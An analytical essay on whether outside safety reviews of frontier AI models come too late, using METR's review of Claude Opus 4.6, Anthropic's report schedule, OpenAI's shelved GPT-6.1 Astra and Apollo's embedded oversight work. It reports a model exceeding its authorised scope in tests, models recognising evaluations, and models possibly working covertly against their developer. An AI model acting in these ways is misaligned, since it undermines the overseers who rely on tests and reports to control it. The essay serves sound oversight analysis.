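Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Five days later, the company said that the model didn't cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. METR's critical review of the related argument appeared on 8 May, after customers had been using the model for 92 days.

The usual reply, that a periodic review informs the next decision, is partly right. METR's main criticisms concerned Anthropic's methods, such as a staff survey that couldn't distinguish a tiny risk from a large one. The same survey would have misled Anthropic about its next model too, so the criticism was still useful after Opus 4.6 was released. There is also some sign that Anthropic listens, since its August report acknowledged the problem of test recognition that METR had raised in March, although Anthropic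 may have planned to do so anyway.

A late review can also draw on evidence that doesn't exist before launch, such as the months of public use that helped reassure METR about Opus 4.6. Reviews can influence people outside the company too. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development has raised concerns in the field, where some people want new regulation.

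Findings about a model's abilities go out of date quickly. Suppose a developer releases a stronger model every 60 days and each review takes 92 days. The review of the first model appears after the second has launched, too late to influence any release before the third. If the third model can do things that the first couldn't, little in the review may apply to it except the criticism of the developer's methods.

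The reply is weakest when a mistake is hard to reverse. After a critical review, a developer can add a filter to a model on its own servers, though some harm may already have happened. It can't add one to copies of open weights that people have downloaded. METR's favourable experience with Opus 4.6 doesn't justify waiting in general, because if that model had been dangerous, people would have discovered the danger through the same three months of public use.

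Anthropic's current schedule allows delays longer than 92 days. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could wait about seven months for the next report, and reviewers would then need another month. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, which shortens the wait considerably. But the policy's rules on outside review apply to the periodic reports and not to these analyses.

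Periodic reviews are therefore useful for checking a developer's methods but poorly suited to checking a particular release. To check a release, an evaluator has to see the evidence before the developer decides whether to release it, even if there is only time to examine the most important claims.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra for October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI named Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

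This is good evidence that a bad result can stop a release at OpenAI, even when no public announcement compels it to stop and it has a commercial reason to go ahead. It is weaker evidence that an outside assessor's finding would have the same effect. OpenAI's staff can rerun a test the same day and have worked with leadership for years, while an outside evaluator may have had the model for a week and be unable to see half of the relevant records. The harder case would be a model that passed OpenAI's own tests but not an outside assessor's.

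Such a disagreement could matter in the safety reviews that OpenAI has added before internal use and before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the Journal's report, goes further and argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this, and described full safety cases (complete, evidence-based arguments about risk) as a goal.

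Apollo's embedded team is examining whether models covertly work against OpenAI, which could provide an early test. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason to answer, but doesn't oblige it to change anything. OpenAI would still decide whether a model moved on to the next stage, even if Apollo found that the model had worked against the company.
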